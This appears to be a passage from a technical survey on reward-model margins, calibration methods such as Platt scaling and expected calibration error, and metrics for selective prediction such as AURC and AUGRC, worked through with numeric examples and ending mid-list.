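The derivative of the loss with respect to d, the score gap, is σ(d) − p, where p is the proportion of annotators who prefer response 1. It is zero when σ(d) = p, so if three-quarters of annotators prefer response 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1. Minimising the loss therefore requires score gaps that match these proportions, as well as the correct order. This is the main reason to expect margins to track correctness in a trained model.

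However, training sets rarely contain p itself. Sun and colleagues note that a typical response appears in just one comparison. With a single label, p is either 0 or 1, so no finite gap minimises the loss. The model learns sensible gaps only if it treats similar pairs alike, so that conflicting labels on those pairs limit the gaps. A network large enough to memorise its training pairs can avoid this limit and become overconfident.

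In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped a random share of the training labels and trained new reward models, with results that fit this account. With 30% flipped, even a pair on which everybody agrees has p = 0.7, so the best gap shrinks to 0.85. Predicted probabilities did move toward 0.5 as the share of flipped labels rose. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labeled preferences, the models kept 93 to 95% of their peak accuracy. Their calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, most likely because the original probabilities were too extreme.

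Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the score differences of a Bradley-Terry network converge to the true differences over most of the input space as the training data grow. But their error bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one response wins. This factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair and 101 when p is 99%, which corresponds to a margin of 4.6. The same error in probability can therefore mean a 25 times larger error in the score difference. This does little harm to abstention, because margins of 4.6 and 7 will usually both clear the threshold.

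Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the margin unchanged, but multiplying both by the same factor changes it. If a model's scores on one prompt are spaced five times too widely, its verdicts on that prompt stay the same but its margins are five times too large. In the ten-pair example from the previous section, this error would raise the margin of one misjudged pair from 0.5 to 2.5. Accuracy at half coverage would drop from 80% to 60%, but accuracy on all ten pairs, which is what an ordinary benchmark reports, would remain 70%.

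*InfAlign* (2024) offers some evidence that the spacing of scores varies by prompt. It used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, then plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points fell well off a straight line, by amounts that differed between prompts. The paper calls this mismatch between scores and ranks miscalibration. The plots show that the same margin can separate many responses on one prompt and few on another, but they include no labels, so they can't show whether the margins are wrong.

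### Right order, wrong distances

Many uses of a reward model need only the order of responses. Best-of-N sampling picks the same response whether the scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 300. Sun and colleagues therefore propose "order consistency" as the goal of reward modeling, meaning that the learned scores should rank any two responses in the same order as the true scores. The scores of a model that achieves this are a strictly increasing transformation of the true scores. They acknowledge that this transformation may change the preference probabilities.

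It may also change which pairs a system abstains on. Suppose pair A has true scores of 1 and 2, and pair B has 4 and 4.5, so A has the larger margin. If a model returns the exponential of each true score, it ranks all four responses correctly, but A's margin becomes 4.7 and B's becomes 35.4. A system answering only one of the two pairs would now pick B. (Transforming the margins themselves, as when the previous section cubed them, cannot cause this, because larger margins remain larger.)

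Sun and colleagues also ask when agreement with noisy labels ensures agreement with the true order. Let ξ be the probability that annotators label a pair correctly, which they assume increases with the true gap. If the model matches the annotations with probability at least 1 − δε, where δ is below 1 and ε below 3/20, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the true gaps, the chance that it ranks a pair correctly is at least

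(1 − ε)ξ² + ε(1 − ξ)².

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model has to match 99.5% of the annotations. The guarantee is 95% for pairs that annotators always label correctly, but only 54% for pairs they label correctly 75% of the time. Results on real preference data fall far short of that agreement, so the theorem is better read as support for the objective than as a guarantee about existing models. Even where the guarantee is strong, it does not cover distances.

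Sun and colleagues propose an alternative model, a plain classifier that predicts from a single response whether it is labeled "chosen" or "rejected". Its log-odds serve as the score, which they interpret as reflecting the response's chance of beating a random opponent. The difference between two scores is therefore not the log-odds that one response beats the other.

### Different models, different units

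The loss also determines the units of the margin. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) compared regression models, trained to predict human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, with Bradley-Terry models, trained on preferences between the same responses. The regression models' scores typically stayed within that range, while the best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.65, so no single margin threshold would suit both kinds of model.

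In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A regression model could therefore fit the ratings perfectly and still assign a margin of zero to pairs where people consistently prefer one response.

Ordinal models have bounded scores as well. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces OPRM, a language model that assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 and uses the average as its score, so no margin can exceed 8. As with WildReward, the average doesn't show how spread out the ratings are. If one response is certain to get a 5 and the other a 4, the margin is 1 and the first response always wins. If the first response is instead equally likely to get a 1 or a 9, the margin is still 1, but it wins only half the time. A filter on the margin treats these cases the same, while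 OPRM's training objective can distinguish them because it uses the full distributions.

Applying the logistic function to a bounded margin does not give the probability that the model ranked the pair correctly. WildReward's scores run from 1 to 4, so the margin is at most 3 and σ(margin) cannot exceed about 95%. At its threshold of 0.2, σ(margin) is 55%, yet the model was right on roughly two-thirds or more of the pairs below that threshold. Treating σ(margin) as a probability would therefore make WildReward look much less accurate than it was.

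### Calibration and ranking quality are separate

The accuracy-coverage curve depends only on the order of the margins, so it measures ranking quality (how well a confidence signal places correct verdicts above incorrect ones) but not calibration.

In the ten-pair example, converting each margin to a probability with the logistic function gives a mean confidence of 76.4%, against an accuracy of 70%. Doubling all the margins raises mean confidence to 85.7% and halving them lowers it to 66.1%, but neither changes the accuracy-coverage curve.

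A model can also be calibrated without ranking pairs well. If it assigned 70% confidence to all ten pairs, its confidence would match its accuracy exactly, but it would be useless for abstention because no threshold could separate one pair from another. Someone who only wants to answer the most reliable 60% of pairs can ignore calibration. Calibration matters when the threshold depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention, as in Chow's rule, or when a system combines the confidences of several models.

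*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer to any reward model whose scores are used in routing or safety decisions, because a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning. For margins, this layer is usually a logistic curve with two adjustable parameters.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling converts a score difference d into a probability with the formula

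confidence = σ(a × d + b),

where a is a slope and b an intercept. The procedure for a reward model is as follows.

1. Set aside labeled pairs that played no part in training the model.
2. For each pair, compute d as the score of the first response minus the score of the second, and record a 1 if the label favors the first response and a 0 otherwise.
3. Find the a and b that minimise the average log loss, −log(confidence) when the record is 1 and −log(1 − confidence) when it is 0.
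4. Apply the fitted formula to a different set of pairs and check its probabilities there.

The slope corrects the units. A slope below 1 means the raw margins were overconfident. WildReward's margins would need a slope several times larger than 1. If the slope is positive and the intercept is zero, the formula preserves the order of the margins.

Step 2 goes wrong on many preference datasets because they always list the chosen response first. Every record is then 1, and d is the signed margin. Increasing b reduces the loss on every pair, including pairs the model ranked incorrectly, so the fit has no finite solution and its confidence approaches 100% for every pair. If the test pairs are also in chosen-first order, their records are all 1 too, so the formula appears perfectly calibrated.

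Using σ(signed margin) as the confidence without any fitting runs into the 100% accuracy problem described earlier, as Shen and colleagues point out. Their repair is to enter each pair twice, once with the chosen response first and a record of 1, and once with the order reversed and a record of 0. The calibration software in *RewardUQ* (2026) symmetrises its evaluation sets in this way too. For Platt scaling, the two copies of a pair with signed margin s together contribute

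−log σ(a × s + b) − log σ(a × s − b).

The total loss is lowest when the intercept b is 0, whatever the slope, so only the slope needs to be fitted. The best slope for the ten pairs is 0.81. This lowers mean confidence from 76.4% to 73.1% and raises the margin that corresponds to 75% confidence from 1.1 to 1.4.

The intercept also has to be zero for the probabilities to be consistent. Swapping two responses should turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.3, and σ(a × d + b) does that only if b is zero. With pairs in their original order, a nonzero intercept means that the labels favor one position. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. If that imbalance held for pairs with equal scores, the intercept would be about −0.13 and the first response would have a 47% chance of being preferred. That intercept would transfer poorly to data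 collected in another way, whether the imbalance came from the annotators' habits or from better responses in second place.

Some evaluators instead fit the curve to absolute margins, labeling correct verdicts 1 and incorrect verdicts 0. The data then contain both labels even if every pair lists the chosen response first. Here the intercept is the log-odds of a correct verdict as the margin approaches zero. Including it also forces mean confidence on the fitting data to equal accuracy.

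### Expected calibration error

The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by stated confidence, takes the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

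For the ten pairs, with the raw margins read through the logistic function and bins 10 points wide, the calculation looks like this.

| Stated confidence | Pairs | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 2 | 55.0% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 60–70% | 2 | 65.6% | 50% | 15.6 |
| 70–80% | 1 | 75.0% | 100% | 25.0 |
| 80–90% | 2 | 84.4% | 50% | 34.4 |
| 90–100% | 3 | 92.9% | 100% | 7.1 |

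The weighted average, or ECE, is 15.6%. With a single bin for all ten pairs, ECE would be 6.4%, the difference between the mean confidence of 76.4% and the accuracy of 70%. With one bin per pair, it would be 34.0%. Only the binning changes between these results, so two published ECEs are comparable only if they use similar binning.

Most of the 15.6% ECE is noise. A perfectly calibrated model with these margins would get 7.6 verdicts right on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so getting 7 right is not evidence of overconfidence. ECE takes absolute values, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE on a finite test, and its ECE is higher when each bin holds few verdicts.

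### Measured calibration of reward models

Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran an early check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, plotting accuracy against the score difference alongside the logistic curve that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A model trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. They used raw margins and tested on data like the training data.

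Peng and colleagues tested WildReward after Platt scaling, fitting the slope and intercept on half of RM-Bench Normal and measuring ECE on the other half. WildReward had an ECE of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. As with their filtering test, the description reads as if they used the signed margin, but they presumably ordered or labeled the pairs in some other way. A fit to the signed margin would have been degenerate and driven both ECEs toward zero.

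WildReward's ECE is close to the lowest this test can measure. If the roughly 1,990 pairs in the held-out half filled ten bins equally, sampling noise would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of around 2%. ArmoRM's 8.81% is too large to be explained by such noise. Platt scaling had already removed differences in units between the two models' margins, so the comparison concerns the shape of the relation between margin and accuracy.

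However, a low ECE doesn't establish that WildReward's margin is good for filtering. A system that ignored the margin and assigned every verdict the same confidence, the average accuracy on the fitting half, would probably also have had an ECE of about 1% on this test. The evidence for filtering comes from the accuracy-coverage curve, where WildReward did reasonably well. The comparison with ArmoRM also isn't a comparison with a typical Bradley-Terry model, since Wang and colleagues class ArmoRM with the regression models.

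OPRM's calibration was tested on single responses from RewardBench. The test grouped its nine ratings into three tiers (1–3 bad, 4–6 normal, 7–9 good) and compared them with tier labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The base model, Qwen-2.5-32B, had an ECE of 26.72% before OPRM training. Training on preference pairs reduced this to 10.62%, and adding tier labels to the training reduced it to 5.18%, though some of that further improvement is to be expected because the test used the same kind of label. Good calibration on tiers does not guarantee good calibration about which of two good responses is better.

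Thies and colleagues studied many reward models on RewardBench 2, leaving out its Ties domain. They converted each response's score into the probability that it is the best of the prompt's four responses, by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of all four exponentials. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the top response gets 61%, although its margin of 1 over the runner-up would give it 73% in a pairwise comparison.

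The better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that in mathematics one small slip makes a response entirely wrong, so a model has less evidence on which to base its confidence. If so, margins should be least trustworthy on the tasks where a checker is easiest to build. Their study doesn't settle whether this holds for pairs, because they prove that calibration about the best of several items neither implies pairwise calibration nor follows from it.

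### Losses that use the strength of a preference

The Bradley-Terry loss treats slight and strong preferences identically, but some datasets record how strong each preference is. For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, annotators rated how much better the chosen response was. Reward model accuracy declined steadily from pairs rated "significantly better" to pairs rated only negligibly better. Strength ratings therefore help indicate which of a reward model's choices are likely to be right, and several losses are designed to make the scores reflect these ratings.

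Wang and colleagues compared three of them on the same data. Their annotators rated each preference as slightly better, better or much better, coded as m = 1, 2 or 3. With s for the signed margin, the losses are

regular: −log σ(s)

margin: −log σ(s − m)

scaled: −m log σ(s).

The margin loss comes from the Llama 2 work, and the scaled loss was new. If annotators rate the chosen response "much better" and its score is currently 1.1 higher than the rejected response's, the regular loss pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.25, the scaled loss with 0.75 and the margin loss with 0.87.

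If 75% of annotators prefer one response in a pair, we can work out where the scores settle by finding the gap that minimises the expected loss, as before.

| Loss | Strength ratings | Best gap | Logistic of that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | not used | 1.10 | 75% |
| Margin | 1 on both sides | 1.78 | 86% |
| Margin | 3 on both sides | 3.70 | 98% |
| Scaled | equal on both sides | 1.10 | 75% |
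| Scaled | 3 for the majority, 1 for the minority | 2.20 | 90% |

With the margin loss, σ(margin) overstates the chance of being right for every pair that isn't evenly split. The scaled loss preserves the Bradley-Terry probabilities when the majority and minority feel equally strongly, and widens the margin only when the majority feels more strongly. Models trained with either loss need recalibration before anyone reads their margins as probabilities.

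The published comparisons measure accuracy with every pair answered, so it is still unknown whether these losses make the margin better at ranking verdicts. Wang and colleagues compared the regular, margin and scaled losses on RewardBench and got 91.5%, 91.5% and 92.7% starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7% starting from their regression model. In the OPRM experiments on role-playing dialogues, a margin loss raised pairwise accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, and from 73.8% to 75.3% when the training set also included general data. These gains are small, but a loss could easily improve the ordering of margins without changing many verdicts, or change many verdicts without improving the ordering.

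The choice of training pairs may matter as much as the loss. Wang and colleagues discarded the 22% of samples whose averaged preference was zero, reasoning that they would add noise. They also dropped tasks on which even the three closest annotators were far apart. This filtering is sensible for accuracy, but it removes the pairs that would teach a model to give small margins when people disagree.

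When nobody has rated preference strength, a model can supply its own estimate. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) uses the reward model's confidence to set a margin score, aiming to space clearly different responses further apart. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for role-playing characters. Its reward model can also generate text, and m is the model's loss on generating the rejected response minus its loss on generating the chosen one. Training therefore requires a wider gap when the chosen response has a much lower loss. Together with further training on unlabeled data, this improved preference ranking by 13% over a standard Bradley-Terry model.

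A margin trained in this way partly reflects how predictable the two texts are. The generation loss in *ChARM*, as written, is a sum over all the words of a response, so a rejected response increases m just by being long. The model's earlier predictions also affect its later confidence, because a pair that was already easy for it gets a wider target gap, whether or not the label is right.

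## How an accuracy-coverage curve is scored

An accuracy-coverage curve gives an accuracy for every threshold, so researchers usually reduce each curve to a single number to compare two models. Some of these numbers are measured at one threshold and others are averaged over all thresholds, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Most papers use selective risk, the error rate among answered pairs, so lower values are better.

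### Measures at a single threshold

The simplest measure is accuracy at a fixed coverage. In the ten-pair example, where the fourth, eighth and tenth most confident verdicts are wrong, the model is 80% accurate at 50% coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning, reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage, along with a summary of the whole curve.

Coverage at a fixed accuracy is the largest share of pairs a model can answer while meeting an accuracy target. The ten-pair model can answer 30% of the pairs if the target is 90%, and 70% if the target is 85%. A small change in the target can change the result a lot, especially on a small test. Choosing the threshold on the same pairs used to report the result also makes the model look better than it is. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns identifying molecules from mass spectra, avoids this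 by measuring risk and coverage on held-out data.

Some systems, such as a judge that may declare a tie, have no adjustable threshold and abstain at whatever rate they learned. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such a system with a method that has a threshold by matching their coverage. It adjusts the threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then compares their risks. Comparing only accuracy on answered questions would ignore how many questions each system skipped.

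Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, combine risk and coverage in one score. For a required confidence τ, a correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ and an abstention scores zero. With τ = 0.75, this is the same trade-off as Chow's rule when the penalty for abstaining is a quarter of the penalty for an error. The ten-pair model averages −0.05 if it answers everything and +0.075 if it answers only its seven most confident pairs. Never answering scores zero, which is a useful baseline. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, Terven and colleagues' trained selector, which decides which answers to release, scored higher than a calibrated confidence filter but lower than never answering.

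### Measures over the whole curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. With N pairs sorted from the largest margin to the smallest,

AURC = (1/N) × Σ (errors among the first k pairs / k), summed over k = 1 to N.

For the ten pairs, the selective risks are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which average 0.153. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. AURC therefore weights coverage of 5–10% as heavily as coverage of 90–95%.

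Interpreting AURC requires two reference points. If the model abstained at random, its expected risk at every coverage would equal its overall error rate, so its expected AURC would be 0.30. If it ranked every correct verdict above every wrong one, the three errors would come last and AURC would be 0.065. Subtracting this second value from the model's actual AURC gives the excess AURC, or E-AURC, which is 0.088 here. The model's AURC is 62% of the way from the random value to the perfect-ordering value.

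*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) introduced the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. Generalized risk is the number of errors among answered pairs divided by the total number of pairs, including those the model declined. At 50% coverage, the model in the ten-pair example has answered five pairs and made one error, so its selective risk is 1/5 but its generalized risk is 1/10. Averaging generalized risk over the ten coverage levels gives an AUGRC of 0.110.

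AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking quality alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a larger margin than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven correct and three wrong verdicts make 21 combinations, and the correct verdict has the larger margin in 16 of them, so AUROC is 0.762.

| Metric | Ten-pair model | Random order (expected) | Perfect order |
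|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 50% coverage | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.300 | 0.065 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.088 | 0.235 | 0 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.110 | 0.165 | 0.060 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.762 | 0.500 | 1 |

All of these require the absolute margin. The signed margin would give any model an AUROC of 1, so an AUROC of exactly 1 on a realistic test set is a good reason to check the code.

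### A better model with a worse ranking

Suppose a second model gets nine of ten pairs right, and its one error has the sixth-largest margin. Its confidence signal is barely better than chance, since only five of the nine correct verdicts have larger margins than the error.

| | Ten-pair model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.762 | 0.556 |
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.065 |
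| E-AURC | 0.088 | 0.055 |
| AUGRC | 0.110 | 0.050 |
| Distance covered from random to perfect AURC | 62% | 39% |

The second model is at least as accurate as the first at every coverage level, so it is the better choice even though its AUROC is lower. Its AURC is slightly below the 0.0647 that the first model would get with a perfect ordering, so no confidence signal could make up for the first model's lower accuracy.

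Here the model with the worse ranking has the better E-AURC, even though E-AURC is supposed to remove the effect of accuracy and measure only ranking quality. Traub and colleagues cite earlier work showing the same problem. Expressing AURC as a share of the distance from random to perfect ordering mostly fixes the problem, and *When should we trust the annotation?* reports a relative AURC for this purpose.

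The choice of metric matters less when comparing several confidence signals on the same verdicts. Accuracy is then fixed, so AURC and E-AURC always rank the signals identically, and AUGRC and AUROC always agree with each other. The two pairs can still disagree because they weight errors with very large margins differently.

### Why confident errors dominate AURC

An error enters the AURC sum at its own rank and stays in it at every higher coverage. If it has the k-th largest margin, it adds

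(1/N) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N).

In the ten-pair example, the errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10 add 0.110, 0.034 and 0.010 to the model's AURC. The error at rank 4, on the pair with a margin of 1.9, accounts for 72% of the total. An error at rank 1 would have added 0.293, 29 times as much as one at rank 10.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the weight of an error for unlimited data. If a share G of all pairs have smaller margins than the misjudged pair, the error has weight −ln(1 − G), which averages 1 but has no upper limit. In AUGRC the weight is proportional to G, so no error can count for more than twice the average. The table scales both weights to average 1.

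| Share of pairs with smaller margins | Weight of an error in AURC | Weight of an error in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.00 |

This makes AURC sensitive to wrong labels. On a test of 2,000 pairs, a model that is really 90% accurate and is more confident in every correct verdict than in any wrong one has an AURC of about 0.005. If the labels for its four most confident verdicts are wrong, AURC rises by 0.014, so mislabeling 0.2% of the pairs nearly quadruples it. AUGRC would rise by only 0.002.

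Traub and colleagues found this in practice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One confidence method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. Its AURC was worse because of a handful of its 446 errors, the ones with the highest confidence, which were on ambiguous or mislabeled images. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which of 13 methods were in the top three on five of six datasets.

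AURC can also improve when a model becomes worse at both accuracy and ranking. For example, one model might be 80% accurate on ten pairs, with its errors at confidence ranks 1 and 10, and another 70% accurate, with its errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6. The 80% model has the higher AUROC, 0.50 against 0.43, but its AURC is worse, at 0.303 against 0.259. AUGRC orders the models as expected, with 0.11 for the 80% model and 0.18 for the other.

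### The case for and against AUGRC

Traub and colleagues argue that selective risk is the right quantity for someone looking at a verdict the system has already accepted, but the wrong one to average over thresholds. A benchmark should instead measure how often any incoming case leads to an undetected error, whether or not the system would go on to accept it. With accuracy a, their metric has a closed form:

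AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

It improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed. It also has a fairly simple meaning. Draw two pairs at random: AUGRC is half the probability that the model gets both wrong, or gets one wrong and has a larger margin on it than on the other. For the ten-pair model, the formula gives 0.050 from imperfect ranking plus 0.045 from the errors themselves, or 0.095. (The figure of 0.110 in the table is a plain average over ten coverage levels, and the difference disappears on large tests.)

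The main argument against AUGRC is that it gives little weight to low coverage, where a model abstains a lot. Generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so coverage levels below 50% receive only a quarter of the total weight, and those below 20% receive 4%. Someone who plans to keep only the clearest tenth of a large pool of pairs would learn almost nothing from it. Both risks rank models identically at any single coverage, so the dispute is only about how to weight the coverage levels.

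In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), Luo, Wu and colleagues defend AURC's heavy weight on confident errors. They argue that confident predictions are still accepted as the threshold rises, so they affect more of the possible operating points. This is a good argument if low coverage is a realistic option and the labels are reliable. Preference labels often aren't reliable, so AUGRC is the safer default for comparing reward models on human votes. AURC is easier to justify on mathematics or code with checked answers.

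The choice of metric also depends on the intended use. For a developer filtering pairs to build a training set, the relevant metric is selective risk, the error rate among the pairs kept. If human reviewers handle every declined pair and make no mistakes, generalized risk is the error rate of the whole process.

An average such as AURC doesn't guarantee that a model works at the threshold someone needs. *CorrectGuard* (2026) predicts whether the decisions of security filters for language models are correct. One of its predictors, which works from quantized inputs, reduced AURC by 18 to 35% relative to an unranked baseline. But when risk was limited to 10%, it retained only 14.4% of one filter's decisions and less than 2% of two others'.

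### What separates a model from the perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot study why selective classifiers fall short of the perfect ordering. For a model with accuracy a on all pairs, a perfect ordering would give 100% accuracy up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. They call the difference between this bound and the model's actual accuracy the selective classification gap. Its integral over coverage is E-AURC. They bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

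- **Bayes noise:** how often even the best possible verdict disagrees with the label, among the answered inputs.
- **Approximation error:** how far the model's verdicts fall short of the best possible ones.
- **Ranking error:** the accuracy lost because the model answers the wrong inputs. It compares the answered inputs with an equal number on which the model has the highest true chance of being right.
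- **Statistical noise:** random variation from a finite test set, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.
- **Residual slack:** losses from imperfect training and from test data that differ from the training data.

The bound needs a correction. As printed, the approximation term is the difference between the model's chance of being right and the probability that the label is 1, so it is zero whenever the model outputs 1, however poor that answer is. If a model always outputs 1 and the label is 1 only 10% of the time, the gap at 10% coverage is 0.9, but the first three terms add up to 0.1. The inequality holds if the approximation term instead measures how far the model's chance of being right falls below that of the best possible answer. But Bayes noise and approximation error then add up to at least the whole gap, even before ranking error is added. The terms are therefore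 better read as possible causes of the gap than as shares of it, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that they interact.

Bayes noise is especially important for preference data. Even the perfect reward model in the previous section was only 90% accurate on the half of the pairs with the largest margins. A perfect ordering of its verdicts would give 100% at the same coverage, but no confidence signal computed from the text could reach that.

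#### The experiments

Rabanser and Papernot tested each cause separately, mostly on images. Small networks had larger gaps than large ones on CIFAR-100 and on a dataset of car photographs. Accuracy-coverage curves were also lower for images that human annotators disagreed about more. Corrupting test images widened the gap, and more severe corruption widened it further. The gap also widened on tissue scans from a hospital not in the training data.

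They then compared four confidence scores on CIFAR-100: the network's highest class probability, the same probability after temperature scaling, a training method that relabels uncertain examples, and an ensemble of five networks. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's outputs by one constant before converting them to probabilities. It clearly reduced expected calibration error but left the gap nearly unchanged. The relabeling method reduced the gap slightly, and the ensemble reduced it the most, because averaging several networks changes how the examples rank by confidence.

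A reward model chooses between two verdicts, so temperature scaling turns the margin into σ(margin/T). This preserves the order of the margins, so AURC, AUGRC and AUROC cannot change.

With three or more options, temperature scaling can change the order of inputs ranked by confidence. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, two inputs have top probabilities of 0.576 and 0.512, but at a temperature of 3 these become 0.411 and 0.428. The same could happen to the verdicts of a judge that may answer A, B or tie, although Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare.

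They also trained a small network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If this network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence ranking has room to improve. On CIFAR-100, the network did considerably better than plain and temperature-scaled probabilities, but hardly better than the ensemble. The same check would work for a reward model, given enough labeled pairs outside the training set.

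#### Larger language models

A smaller experiment tested two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open language model, on multiple-choice questions. The last column below divides E-AURC by its expected value for a random ordering, which is −a ln a for accuracy a. A perfect ordering scores 0%, and a random one scores 100% on average.

| Model and test | Accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
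| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 37% |

Rabanser and Papernot conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap, and E-AURC does fall, but only because the larger model made fewer mistakes. The last column barely changes, so the larger model's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

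Question difficulty had a much bigger effect. For the 4B model on MMLU, E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The expected E-AURC of a random ordering is at most about 0.37 at any accuracy, so on the noisiest questions, ordering by the model's confidence closed at most 14% of the gap between a random ordering and a perfect one.

### What a fair report includes

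#### Baselines and domains

A plot of the curve should also show the perfect-ordering bound and a horizontal line at full-coverage accuracy, which represents random abstention. Without them, a reader can't tell whether 90% accuracy at half coverage reflects a good confidence signal or a model that was already 89% accurate at full coverage.

Results for each domain matter because a filter may only be keeping the easier tasks, which could be partly true of WildReward. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on refusal pairs, with wide margins, and 65% accurate on an equal number of code pairs, with narrow margins. Even if the margin doesn't predict correctness within either domain (an AUROC of 0.5), the pooled AUROC is 0.68.

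Gains in one domain may also fail to carry over to another. Terven and colleagues trained their selector on TriviaQA, where it raised mean coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The same selector did worse on NQ-Open than never answering would have.

Terven and colleagues combine results by dividing total errors by total answers. Averaging the percentages would give a setting with very few answers as much weight as one with many. Pooling confidence scores is riskier than pooling these counts. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that AURC on predictions pooled from five separately calibrated models can differ appreciably from the average of the five AURCs. Reward models' scores can differ far more in scale, so an evaluator should compute a curve for each model and then average the curves.

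#### Error bars

The bootstrap gives error bars for a whole curve. An evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping all pairs from a prompt together, recomputes the curve, and repeats this many times. The spread of the curves at each coverage level gives an interval. An evaluator comparing two confidence signals should use the same draws for both, so that neither gets an easier sample. Terven and colleagues did this with 10,000 draws, resampling their three training runs as well as the questions. They widened their intervals to 99% because they were making five comparisons.

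Traub and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples and applied a significance test to the 500 paired results. This overstates the certainty of their method rankings, because drawing more resamples from one test set makes the test more significant without adding new data.

Estimating an accuracy near 90% with a 95% interval of ±5 points takes about 140 independent pairs. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so its curve would be less precise than that below 40% coverage. AURC weights this part of the curve the same as the rest.

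#### Ties and conventions

When pairs have tied margins, their order can change AURC even though the model hasn't changed. If the ten margins are rounded down to whole numbers, three pairs share a margin of 1 and four share a margin of 0. AURC is then 0.096 if the software lists correct verdicts first within each tied group, and 0.191 if it lists errors first. The average over random orders is 0.143, which is the fair value to report. Sorting by margin and then by a column that records correctness would produce one of the extremes without warning.

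Rabanser and Papernot recommend storing scores at higher precision and adding a tiny amount of random noise to break any remaining ties. They advise against calibration methods that group scores into bins, because all the scores in a bin become tied.

PPE excludes pairs with tied labels when computing accuracy, so its results describe only pairs with a clear winner. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* extends selective ranking to data with tied pairs and derives the best abstention strategies for them.

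Software packages also compute AURC differently. The average over ten coverage levels is 0.153, but joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area from 10% to 100% coverage gives 0.138. Dividing that area by the width of the interval, as the Pap smear study does, gives 0.154. Another estimator, from Zhou and colleagues' AURC paper, gives 0.143. These differences are negligible with thousands of pairs but not with a few dozen, so a report on a small test should include the formula used.

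### Training directly on AURC

A developer can also train a model to improve its AURC. Luo and colleagues do this with Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR), which they apply to language models that answer questions and state their confidence in words.

1. Sample several answers to each of several prompts, each with a stated confidence.
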